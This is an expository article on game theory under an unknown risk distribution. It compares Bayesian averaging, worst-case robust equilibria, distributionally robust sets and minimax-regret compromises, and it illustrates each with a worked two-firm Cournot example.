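# Robust Bayesian Nash equilibrium when the distribution of the risk is unknown

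## The setting and a two-firm example

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Chance often matters too. For example, two producers may have to commit to an output before either knows how much customers will pay. The standard theory assumes that the players know the probability of each outcome. A robust Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a solution for players who don't know those probabilities. It draws on Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as data arrive, and on robust optimization, which looks for decisions that still perform acceptably when their assumptions are wrong. Researchers disagree about how to combine the two. Depending on the model, a player may average over the uncertainty, prepare for every outcome, prepare for the worst of a set of probability distributions, or average several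 worst cases.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

In a game, each player j chooses an action x_j from a set of available actions and receives a payoff u_j(x_j, x_−j), where x_−j denotes the actions of all the other players. A best response is an action that maximizes u_j when the other players' actions are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one per player, in which every action is a best response to the others. John Nash proved in 1950 and 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomize over their actions.

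Now add a random quantity ξ, the underlying risk, which affects payoffs and which no player controls. It might be next year's demand. Each player has to act before ξ appears, so each can at best maximize an expected payoff. Liu, Su and Xu (2024), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium and Its Application*, define a stochastic Nash equilibrium as a list of actions in which, for every player j,

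x_j maximizes E_Q[u_j(x_j, x_−j, ξ)],

where Q is the probability distribution of ξ and E_Q is the average under Q. Nothing in the logic of equilibrium has changed. The expected payoff has simply taken the place of the payoff.

The definition depends on Q. *Finite-sample guarantees for data-driven forward-backward operator methods* (2025) points out that the equilibrium conditions contain an expected value, which nobody can compute without the distribution. One way around this is to sample. *On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria* (2017) assumes a source of random draws that gives, for any combination of actions, a noisy but on average correct estimate of how a player's payoff would change with its own action. An algorithm can then approach the equilibrium without a formula for the expected value. But this requires many draws from the true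 distribution, and a firm with five years of sales figures, or one launching a new product, lacks these.

### Three things a player may doubt

Players who are unsure of the distribution of ξ are unsure about something outside the game, such as the weather, a fuel price or the state of demand. Their beliefs about one another do not affect it. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* (2016) studies this uncertainty on its own, in a model where no player has private information and every player has only partial information about the distribution that generates the payoffs.

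A player may also be unsure what its rivals are like. For instance, a rival knows its own costs, but others do not. Game theorists call such private knowledge a type. John Harsanyi's theory of Bayesian games gives each player a belief about the others' types. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE) consists of strategies that say what each type will do, each maximizing expected payoff under that belief. Liu and colleagues stress that a player's decision in a BNE varies with what that player has privately learned, whereas a player facing only an outside risk picks one action in advance. The word "Bayesian" is used for both models, which tends to hide this structural difference. A player can face both problems, and can doubt the distribution of types just as it can doubt the distribution of demand.

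Finally, a player may know the risk and the rivals' payoffs but still not trust the rivals to play their equilibrium strategies. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) protects each player against rivals' departures from equilibrium behaviour, up to a limit ε. In its experiments with four firms selling in three markets, this protection led the firms to cut production in case the others produced too much.

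What follows mainly concerns uncertainty about the outside risk. The unknown distribution of types matters chiefly because it raises the further question of whether players should plan before or after they learn their own type.

### Ambiguity

Not knowing whether a fair coin will land heads is different from not knowing whether the coin is fair. Economists have argued about whether this difference should affect people's choices since at least the 1920s, when Frank Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty. The best-known argument that it should is a thought experiment about two urns in Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 of each. A player names a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if the colour matches.

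Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. Yet they preferred betting on red from Urn II to betting on red from Urn I, and they had the same preference for black. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because together they imply that red and black are each more likely in Urn II than in Urn I. Every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must sum to one in each urn and cannot both be higher in Urn II. A smaller group preferred Urn I for both colours, and no assignment of probabilities fits their choices either, for the same reason.

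Ellsberg's example is forceful because many respondents kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict, which suggests the choices were not careless slips. One of these respondents was Leonard Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice the preferences violate. Others, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, did not violate the axioms or said that they would not. Ellsberg put hypothetical bets to a circle of colleagues, so their answers are poor evidence of how common the pattern is, though many later laboratory experiments have also found it. The answers are better evidence that a thoughtful person can hold such preferences and defend them.

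Ellsberg called the feature that distinguishes the urns "ambiguity". He meant a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and consistency, and that can be high even when information is plentiful but conflicting. The theory of games with an unknown distribution uses the word more narrowly, to mean not knowing the probability distribution of a risk, as opposed to not knowing its outcome. A player's ambiguity set is the set of distributions the player considers possible.

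Such a set can reproduce the urn choices. Suppose that someone believes Urn I contains between 40 and 60 red balls, and values each bet at its lowest possible expected prize. A bet on red is then worth $40, since there may be only 40 red balls, and a bet on black is also worth $40, since there may be only 40 black ones. Either bet on Urn II is worth $50. No single probability can produce both $40 valuations, because they come from different compositions of the same urn. Someone who thinks each composition is as likely as its mirror image will average them, value every bet at $50, and have no reason to avoid Urn I. Ellsberg favoured a rule between these two, in which people don't actually expect the worst but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

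### Prior, posterior and two measures of distance

A player who averages over the candidate distributions needs a weight for each one. These weights are called the prior before the player sees data and the posterior afterwards. The player computes the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's prior weight by the probability of the observed data under that candidate, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

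Suppose that demand ξ is either 6 or 12, and that a firm considers two candidate distributions, which give high demand probability 1/4 and 3/4. The prior gives each candidate a weight of 1/2. The firm then observes one year of high demand. Multiplying each prior weight by the probability of high demand gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the posterior weights are 1/4 and 3/4. A second year of high demand would raise the second candidate's weight to 9/10. If the true probability is 1/2, however, no amount of data can lead the firm to it because it is not one of the candidates, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

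A player who prepares for a set of distributions must define that set. The player usually starts with a best guess, called the nominal distribution, and includes every distribution within some radius of it. This requires a measure of distance between distributions, and most of the literature uses one of two.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from a nominal distribution P is, when the outcomes are discrete,

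KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(ξ) · ln( q(ξ) / p(ξ) ),

the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Let P give even odds to 6 and 12, and let Q put 3/4 on 6 and 1/4 on 12. Then KL(Q‖P) = 0.75 · ln 1.5 + 0.25 · ln 0.5, which is about 0.131. Exchanging the two distributions gives about 0.144. The measure is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, explain, the two orderings produce two different ambiguity sets. If Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out, the divergence is infinite. A KL set around a nominal distribution can thus change the odds of the outcomes in it but can never introduce a new one.

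The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand and the distance as the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work of a move is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. (The general definition allows that distance to be raised to a power p; here p is 1.) In the example, turning P into Q means moving a quarter of the probability from 12 to 6, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If the two possible demands had been 6 and 7, the same change in the odds would have given a Wasserstein distance of only 0.25, while the KL divergence would have stayed at 0.131. The two measures differ even more when the outcomes themselves shift slightly. Between even odds on 5.9 and 12.1 and even odds on 6 and 12, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, but the KL divergence is infinite.

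The right measure for a player depends on what it might be wrong about. A firm can use KL if it is sure of the possible levels of demand but not of how often each occurs. It has more reason to use Wasserstein if it suspects that the levels themselves are wrong.

### The two firms

In 1838, the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot introduced the standard model of firms that compete by choosing quantities. A small version of it is enough to compare the ways of handling ambiguity. Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Firm 1 chooses a quantity q1 and firm 2 a quantity q2 before either knows demand. The price is then ξ − q1 − q2, where ξ is either 6 or 12. *Discrete Approximation of Two-Stage Stochastic and Distributionally Robust Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017) treats a richer duopoly, in which the firms build capacity before they observe demand and compete afterward.

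Firm 1 earns q1 · (ξ − q1 − q2). If it plans on a mean demand of m1, it expects q1 · (m1 − q1 − q2). Raising output by a little brings in the current price on the extra units but lowers the price on all the others, and the two effects balance when m1 − 2·q1 − q2 = 0. So the best responses are

q1 = (m1 − q2)/2 and q2 = (m2 − q1)/2.

Each firm produces less when it expects the other to produce more. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the equilibrium:

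q1 = (2·m1 − m2)/3 and q2 = (2·m2 − m1)/3.

Both quantities are at least zero for any means between 6 and 12.

When both firms know that the odds are even, m1 = m2 = 9 and each produces 3. The price is 0 if demand is low and 6 if it is high, so each firm earns either 0 or 18, and 9 on average. Neither can earn a higher average profit by changing its output alone. For example, against a rival producing 3, an output of 4 earns an average of 4 × (9 − 7) = 8, and an output of 2 earns an average of 2 × (9 − 5) = 8.

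The firms can plan on different means. If firm 1 stays with 9 and firm 2 plans on 6, the outputs become 4 and 1. Firm 2's caution lowers its own output by 2, and firm 1 makes up part of the reduction by producing 1 more. This assumes that each firm correctly anticipates the other's quantity, but not that it knows how the other chose it. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own equilibrium, in which a player takes the rivals' actions as fixed and does not need to know what problems they are solving.

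Because profit is linear in ξ, a firm's expected profit at given quantities depends on the distribution only through its mean, so the ambiguity affects the game only through the two numbers m1 and m2. For any positive quantity the firm produces, the worst distribution is the one with the lowest mean. The four ways of handling the ambiguity therefore differ here only in the value they use for m_j: the mean averaged over the posterior, the lowest possible demand, the lowest mean in the ambiguity set, or the posterior average of such lowest means. Distrust of the rival has a similar effect. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* shows that, in Cournot competition, guarding against the rivals' deviations amounts to playing the ordinary game with a higher unit cost. In the two-firm formula, a unit cost of 1.5 has the same effect as lowering m_j by 1.5. If both firms produce 2.5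 instead of 3, an observer cannot tell from their output alone which doubt they are acting on.

This simple result depends on letting the price fall below zero. The price never does so at outputs of 3 and 3, but the assumption still affects what a firm would earn by producing more. If the price could not go below zero, a firm whose rival produces 3 could produce 4.5 and earn nothing when demand is low and 20.25 when it is high. Its average profit would be 10.125, more than the 9 it averages by producing 3, because it would no longer lose money by overproducing when demand is low. With this price floor, outputs of 4 and 4 form an equilibrium, and each firm averages 8.

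Lagerlöf (2006), in *Insisting on a Non-Negative Price*, observes that economists had rarely required prices to be non-negative, though the requirement is natural, and shows that it can create several equilibria where the model without it has one. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2019), in *On the Equilibrium Uniqueness in Cournot Competition with Demand Uncertainty*, give conditions on the distribution of demand that restore a single equilibrium. One condition is that when demand exceeds a given level, the average excess never grows as that level rises. A demand of 6 or 12 with equal probability fails this condition, because the average excess is just over 3 at a level just below 6, but 6 at a level of 6. A negative price can represent the cost of disposing of unsold goods, and allowing it keeps profit linear in ξ.

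## The Bayesian view that one averaged distribution is enough

A Bayesian player who does not know the odds of high demand treats them like any other unknown. The player assigns a probability to each candidate distribution, averages the distributions using those probabilities, and acts on the average. If this approach is right, no separate theory of ambiguity is needed, because averaging turns doubt about a distribution into an ordinary distribution.

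### Harsanyi's model

Until the 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with players who knew the rules of their game, including one another's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed this to an infinite regress of beliefs. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, because that belief affects firm 2's price. This chain of beliefs never ends, so a model that follows it needs probabilities over costs, probabilities over those probabilities, and so on.

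Harsanyi solved this problem by including everything a player privately knows, along with its beliefs about the others, in the player's type. He then added an imaginary lottery at the start of the game that draws the players' types from a joint distribution. Every player knows the distribution but sees only its own type. A firm that has drawn high costs can then compute the chance that its rival's costs are high too, and what a high-cost rival would believe about the firm. The same distribution determines every level of belief. This turns uncertainty about the rules of the game into uncertainty about a chance event, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

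The new game is equivalent to the old one only if each player treats a personal probability exactly like a known frequency of the same size. Harsanyi adopts this as a postulate, which excludes players who, like Ellsberg's typical respondent, prefer to bet on known frequencies.

The solution of such a game is a BNE. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, define it at the interim stage, when each player knows its own type but not its rivals'. They write the definition with losses. With payoffs, it is a list of strategies s_1, …, s_n such that, for every player j and every type t_j,

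x_j = s_j(t_j) maximizes E[u_j(x_j, s_−j(t_−j), t_j, t_−j) | t_j].

The average runs over the rivals' types t_−j, using the probabilities that player j holds after learning t_j.

For example, suppose firm 2 in the quantity game has a unit cost of either 0 or 3, with equal odds, and only firm 2 observes it. Firm 1 still has no costs, and mean demand is 9. Firm 2 produces (9 − c − q1)/2 when its cost is c, and firm 1 responds to firm 2's average output. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 3.5, while firm 2 produces 2.75 if its cost is 0 and 1.25 if its cost is 3. If firm 1 knew that firm 2's cost was 0, it would produce only 3. A low-cost firm 2 therefore sells less than it would if it could prove its cost was low.

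### An average over an outside risk

When the players' doubt concerns demand, there is no private type for an action to depend on. Liu and colleagues define a Bayesian average Nash equilibrium (BANE) as a list of actions x_1, …, x_n such that, for every player j,

x_j maximizes E_θj[ E_ξ|θj[ u_j(x_j, x_−j, ξ) ] ],

where θ_j labels the candidate distributions of ξ. The inner average is the expected payoff under one candidate. The outer average runs over the candidates, weighted by player j's own posterior, which may rest on more or fewer observations than a rival's.

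A BNE is thus a list of functions, while a BANE is a list of numbers. In the example with private costs, the BNE consisted of three quantities for two firms. If firm 2's cost could take any value between 0 and 3, the BNE would include a curve giving firm 2's quantity at each cost.

Harsanyi's model includes this kind of averaging before it introduces types. He first separates the features of the payoffs that nobody knows from those that somebody knows. Each player then averages over the features that nobody knows, using its own probabilities. In the quantity game, this step replaces demand with its mean.

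### Why doubt about the odds drops out

Let π(θ) be a player's posterior weight on candidate θ, and p(ξ|θ) the probability of ξ under that candidate. With the rivals' actions fixed, the player's objective is

Σ_θ π(θ) · Σ_ξ p(ξ|θ) · u(x, ξ) = Σ_ξ [ Σ_θ π(θ) · p(ξ|θ) ] · u(x, ξ).

Both sides add up the same terms in a different order. Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the predictive distribution. It is a single distribution of ξ, and the player needs nothing else to choose an action.

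In the two-firm game, suppose the chance that ξ = 12 is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal weight on each. The predictive chance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, so both firms plan on a mean of 9 and each produces 3, as if they knew the odds were even. At those outputs, each firm's expected profit is 5.4 if the chance is 0.3 and 12.6 if it is 0.7, which averages to 9. Replacing 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.9 would widen the gap between these expected profits without changing either firm's output.

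The result holds for any shape of u, so profit need not be linear in demand. It still holds with a price floor or for a firm whose owners dislike risk. It does require that the candidate affect the payoff only through ξ, and that the player weight each candidate's expected payoff only by its probability. A player who gives extra weight to the bad candidates violates the second condition.

Doubt about the odds still matters over time. After one year of high demand, a firm that was certain of even odds still puts the chance of another high year at 0.5, while the firm with candidates of 0.3 and 0.7 raises it to 0.58. For the same reason, before any data arrive, the doubting firm gives two low years in a row a chance of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for the certain firm. If two low years in a row would bankrupt it, the doubting firm therefore sees a higher risk of bankruptcy. It can still act on one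 predictive distribution, but that distribution must cover pairs of years. When the doubt concerns the distribution of types, a player's own type is also evidence, so the player has to reweight the candidates after learning it, as Tao and Xu show.

### Savage's axioms and the dispute over Ellsberg

So far the player has had a probability for each candidate. Bayesians justify this by arguing that anyone whose choices are consistent enough already behaves as if they had such probabilities. Frank Ramsey worked out a first version of this argument in 1926, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) recount in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. If someone is indifferent between a sure gain worth 6 to them and a ticket worth 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise, their degree of belief in rain is 0.6. Ramsey had to assume that people maximize expected utility, whereas Savage, in 1954, derived both the utilities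 and the probabilities from axioms about preferences.

Savage's argument relies heavily on two axioms. The first requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on, so that bets reveal which event the person thinks more likely. The second, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two options give the same result in some event, that result not affect the choice between them. Together with a consistent ranking of all options and some technical conditions, these axioms imply a single probability distribution. According to Machina and Siniscalchi, even Knight, whose name is now associated with the opposite view, held that people facing an unmeasurable uncertainty form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability.

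Ellsberg's other well-known urn problem directly challenges the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black. When a $100 prize for yellow is added to both bets, most people switch and prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. The switch violates the principle because the addition is the same for both bets. But it is easy to explain, since people choose the known chance both times, first one third and then two thirds. John Maynard Keynes had already doubted the ranking requirement in 1921. He thought that a person setting out for a walk may find rain neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

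In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) give the Bayesian reply. They call a choice rational if the person does not regret it after hearing it analysed, without learning any new facts. Ellsberg's choices seem to pass this test when people consider them one at a time, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein put them in a sequence. One ball is drawn from an urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. A person may first pay $3 for a bet that returns $10 if the ball is yellow. The person then learns whether it is yellow and, if it is not, bets on black or red to win $10.

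Suppose the person values each plan at its lowest possible expected payoff. Without the $3 purchase, the best plan is to bet on black, which is worth $3.33. With it, the best plan is to bet on red, because red and yellow together make up a known two thirds of the urn, and this is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67. Someone who follows the best plan therefore bets on red after paying the $3 and on black otherwise. But by the time of the bet, yellow has been ruled out, the $3 is gone, and the odds and prizes are the same either way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as basing the choice on a sunk cost. A defender could answer that the bet on red completes a hedge, but with yellow ruled out there is nothing left to hedge. Abandoning the plan also causes problems, since it can lead people to choose plainly inferior options or turn down free information.

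This is a serious problem for anyone who uses worst cases to make decisions in stages. It does not affect a firm that sets one quantity once, although Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that one-shot models often simplify longer decisions.

Bayesians also explain why people make Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet at unknown odds may be able to manipulate them, so it makes sense to be wary. People then stay wary in experiments where nobody can do this. On this account, caution is sensible when an opponent could manipulate the odds but a mistake when the uncertainty is about the weather or demand. Someone betting on Urn I can also toss a fair coin to choose the colour, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A producer has no equivalent option, because it always gains from high demand and cannot switch to betting on low demand.

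Savage's axioms don't determine which probability a person should hold, and choosing one is most of the problem for a firm with little data. In the two-firm game, a firm that put a weight of 0.9 on the lower candidate would have a predictive chance of 0.34 and plan on a mean of 8.04. This is as consistent with the axioms as planning on a mean of 9. After publishing their critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded in a *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

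### Whether the players must share a prior

Harsanyi's lottery also requires the players to derive their beliefs from one distribution. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, calls this the common prior assumption. It allows people to hold different probabilities only because they have different information. Aumann defends it by arguing that probabilities are unlike tastes, since people sensibly ask experts how likely something is but not what to like, and they criticize wishful thinking. He argues that two people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing.

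Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Without a common prior, players can hold different beliefs about each other's moves, and both can expect to profit from a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses. In an example from Aumann's 1987 paper, each player expects to win 9 with probability two thirds and lose 9 with probability one third. Both therefore expect to gain 3, although their gains must sum to zero.

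Aumann argued that Bayesian rational players who share a common prior will play a correlated equilibrium, in which they can act on related signals. Gul (1998) rejected this argument in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. If the model's possible states of the world are only a notation for what the players now believe about one another, the players never held a prior at an earlier stage, so it is meaningless to assume that they shared one. If the states describe a real earlier stage, Gul considers the model un-Bayesian and objects both to the shared prior and to the idea that players have beliefs about their own actions.

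Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, use an example of Gul's to answer the charge that the assumption is meaningless. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Ann thinks these two values are equally likely whether or not it is raining. No common prior can produce these beliefs, because if Bob's state of mind were unrelated to the weather, as Ann thinks, he would give rain the same probability in both states of mind.

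Suppose a ticket's payoff depends on the weather and on Bob's probability of rain. If that probability is 0.4, the ticket pays 0 in rain and 0.20 in dry weather. If it is 0.5, the ticket pays 0.22 in rain and 0.02 in dry weather. Ann always values the ticket at 0.11 and Bob always values it at 0.12, and both know this. Bonanno and Nehring prove that, for two people, a weak form of the common prior assumption is equivalent to the absence of any such open disagreement. The assumption can therefore be stated in terms of present beliefs, with no earlier stage. It also looks doubtful in practice, since firms in the same industry often publish different forecasts and stand by them.

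Games with differing priors are possible. Harsanyi credits Reinhard Selten with a version of the model that treats each type as a separate player and works even when no common distribution exists. But in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi preferred consistent beliefs unless there was a special reason to give them up.

A BANE does not require a common prior. If firm 1 weights the two candidates equally and firm 2 puts 0.9 on the lower one, firm 1 plans on a mean of 9 and produces 3.32, while firm 2 plans on a mean of 8.04 and produces 2.36. Aumann's concern that differing priors permit almost any outcome does not apply here, because the firms disagree only about demand and correctly anticipate each other's output. In his example, the players disagree about each other's moves. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also disputes the claim that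 anything can happen without a common prior.

It is less clear how firms with different beliefs about demand anticipate each other's output. Tao and Xu assume that the players know one another's priors, which avoids adding another hierarchy of beliefs. Without this assumption, a firm would have to guess its rival's prior, its rival's guess about its own prior, and so on, which is the regress that Harsanyi set out to avoid.

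## The distribution-free view that players should prepare for every outcome

A firm with little data may have no good reason to choose one estimate of the probability of high demand over another, but it can often say which levels of demand are possible. In *Robust Game Theory* (2006), Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas built a theory of games that requires players to know only the possible values of an unknown quantity, not their probabilities. They used the method of robust optimization, which is to list those values, find the worst result each decision could have, and choose the decision whose worst result is best.

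### Equilibrium without probabilities

Aghassi and Bertsimas studied games with finitely many actions. The players do not know the table of payoffs, only a bounded set U of tables that contains it. If ξ stands for the true table, a robust-optimization equilibrium is a list of actions x_1, …, x_n such that, for every player j,

x_j maximizes min_{ξ ∈ U} u_j(x_j, x_−j, ξ).

If the players randomize, u_j is an average over their random draws but not over ξ. Loizou (2015) points out in *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* that the model also assumes common knowledge that every player guards against the worst case.

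An equilibrium always exists, by nearly the same argument that Nash used. When the rivals' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff under any one table is linear in the probabilities it gives its own actions. Its worst-case payoff is the lowest of these linear functions and is therefore concave. This means a mixture of two strategies has a worst case at least as good as the average of their separate worst cases, so a mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Small changes in the rivals' strategies change the worst-case payoff only slightly, because U is bounded. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a list of strategies that are all best responses to one another. Radi (2017), in *Robust games*, proved existence for a wider class of games and applied the result to a Cournot duopoly, where a firm does not choose from a finite table.

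In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a player who randomizes does no better than it would with any one of the actions it mixes, but under the distribution-free view it can do better. Suppose a trader can stock either umbrellas, which earn 10 in rain, or sunglasses, which earn 10 in dry weather, and each earns nothing otherwise. Either choice could earn nothing, but tossing a coin between them gives an expected 5 in any weather. The coin helps for the same reason it helps someone betting on Ellsberg's Urn I, and only if the weather cannot depend on the result of the toss.

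The ex post equilibrium, an older distribution-free solution, is stricter. It is a list of actions that forms a Nash equilibrium for every possible ξ, so no player would want to change its action even after learning ξ. The standard example is bidding one's true value in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimization equilibrium, but the reverse is not always true. The first claim holds because an action that does at least as well as an alternative in every outcome also has a worst result at least as good. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021) note in *Compromise, Don't Optimize* that ex post equilibria often do not exist.

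### The two firms plan on low demand

In the quantity game, demand is either 6 or 12. Whatever a firm produces, it earns less when demand is low, so each firm maximizes its profit at ξ = 6. Setting m1 = m2 = 6 in the earlier formula gives an output of 2 for each firm. Each then earns 4 if demand is low and 16 if it is high, whereas firms that plan on even odds produce 3 each and earn 0 or 18. The game has no ex post equilibrium, because no pair of outputs is an equilibrium at both levels of demand. Firms would produce 2 each if they knew demand was low and 4 each if they knew it was high.

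Radi proves that robust-optimization equilibria are ε-Nash equilibria of the game without uncertainty, which means that no player can gain more than some amount ε by changing its action alone. The size of ε measures how far these outputs are from the ordinary equilibrium. If demand in the game without uncertainty is fixed at 9 and the rival produces 2, a firm earns 10 by producing 2 and could earn 12.25 by producing 3.5, so ε is 2.25.

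*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) studies how such equilibria change as the level of uncertainty, λ, rises from zero to one. If demand can lie anywhere within 3λ of 9, each firm produces 3 − λ and could gain 2.25λ² by changing only its own output. When λ is 0.1, the possible gain is only 0.0225. Radi's result is therefore reassuring when the range of outcomes is narrow, but when the range is wide, ε can be so large that many other pairs of outputs would satisfy the same condition.

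The approach is attractive because nobody has to supply a probability. Firms that publish different forecasts may still agree on the range of possible demand, and then they don't need to share a prior. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk think it unlikely that firms form a specific distribution over the demand they face, but plausible that they set bounds on it using experts' most optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. Using bounds can also make a problem easier to solve. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk observe that when firms are unsure of the whole demand curve, the Bayesian solution is generally intractable except under very specific priors.

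Each firm still needs to know the other's lower bound on demand. If firm 2 thought that demand could fall to 5, it would plan on 5 and produce 1.33, and firm 1 would respond with 2.33. If firm 1 has to guess firm 2's bound, and firm 2 has to guess what firm 1 has guessed, Harsanyi's regress returns with bounds in place of probabilities.

### The case against planning on the worst

The main objection is that worst-case players ignore most of what they know. Suppose demand has been high in 99 of the last 100 years. A Bayesian firm that puts the chance of high demand at 0.99 plans on a mean of 11.94, and two such firms produce 3.98 each. Two worst-case firms produce 2 each. They would do the same if high demand were 100 instead of 12, since only the lowest possible demand affects their choice. Yet the lowest possible demand is often the hardest number to determine. If the firms admit a remote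 possibility that demand is 3, they halve their output to 1, and if they admit that it could be 0, they stop producing. Data are of limited help because no finite sales record rules out a year worse than any so far.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk report a similar result for price competition, where worst-case reasoning leads two firms that don't know each other's costs to both shut down. Each firm can always imagine a rival with costs low enough to undercut it.

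This much caution makes sense if one bad year would ruin the firm, or if an opponent chooses the outcome. It is harder to justify for a firm that could survive a loss and whose demand depends on the weather. One remedy is a compromise in which players prepare for a set of distributions instead of a set of outcomes. Loizou shows that this approach can include Nash, Bayesian and robust games as special cases. Another remedy keeps the set of outcomes but changes what the player tries to protect.

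### Limiting regret

Savage, whose axioms support the Bayesian view, also proposed the standard alternative to worst-case payoffs in 1951. An action's regret for a given outcome is how much less it earns than the best action for that outcome would have earned. The player chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. A disaster that no action could have prevented causes no regret, so it does not affect the choice.

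Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, applied this rule to players who do not know their rivals' types. Each player knows its own type t_j and a set T(t_j) of types that the rivals might have. Its regret, when the rivals have types t_−j, is

R_j = max_x u_j(x, s_−j(t_−j), t_j) − u_j(s_j(t_j), s_−j(t_−j), t_j).

In a minimax-regret equilibrium, every type of every player chooses its action to minimize the largest R_j over the types in T(t_j). The rivals' strategies are fixed, so a player's regret comes only from not knowing their types, not from failing to predict how each type behaves. Hyafil and Boutilier prove, again with Kakutani's theorem, that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may randomize, though it may have none if they can't.

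In the earlier game, where mean demand is 9 and firm 2 privately knows whether its unit cost is 0 or 3, the minimax-regret equilibrium has the same outputs as the BNE with even odds, so firm 1 produces 3.5. If firm 1 learned its rival's cost, it would want to produce either 3.125 or 3.875, and 3.5 is halfway between them. If the low cost had a probability of 0.9 instead, firm 1 would produce only 3.1 in the BNE, but its minimax-regret output would not change. If firm 1 planned for the worst case, it would assume its rival had the low cost and produce 3.

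Players need only a list of possible types to minimize their maximum regret. Hyafil and Boutilier had in mind auctions and similar markets in which the organizer knows bounds on what a buyer would pay but not the exact amount. But finding an action's regret requires finding the best action for every combination of rival types. They warn that calculating minimax regret directly is often infeasible when there are many decisions or possible payoff functions.

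### Compromises between beliefs

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk extend the idea to games with several stages and to players who hold a set of priors. Each player updates every prior by Bayes' rule. At each decision, the player calculates how much each action would lose compared with the best action under each resulting belief, and chooses the action whose largest loss is smallest. A perfect compromise equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which every player does this at every decision. Every finite game has one. If each player has a single prior, it reduces to perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual extension of BNE to games with several stages. If each prior assigns probability one to a single outcome, the set of priors is equivalent to a list of outcomes without probabilities. In a game where everyone moves at once, an ex post equilibrium is a perfect compromise equilibrium in which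 the largest loss is zero.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk solve the Cournot game with unknown demand. When costs are zero and the price falls by one for each unit sold, as in the two-firm example, each firm produces

q = (lowest demand + highest demand)/6,

and its largest loss is (highest demand − lowest demand)²/16. With demands of 6 and 12, each firm produces 3. If its rival produces 3, a firm would want to produce 1.5 when demand is low and 4.5 when it is high. Producing 3 costs it 2.25 in either case.

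Firms that plan for the worst case and produce 2 each have no regret when demand is low. When demand is high, each earns 16, but either could have earned 25 by producing 5, so its regret is 9. The compromise reduces this regret but lowers the guaranteed profit from 4 to 0. Neither rule is better for every firm. A firm with debts to pay cares about the guaranteed profit, while a manager who must later justify the decision may care more about regret.

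The losses from not knowing demand can be small. In an example where both the height and the slope of the demand curve may differ from their expected values by 5 per cent, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk find that a firm loses at most about 1 per cent of monopoly profit. Demand is much more uncertain in the two-firm example, where it can be up to a third above or below 9. The loss there is 2.25, which is 11 per cent of the 20.25 that a monopolist would earn at a demand of 9.

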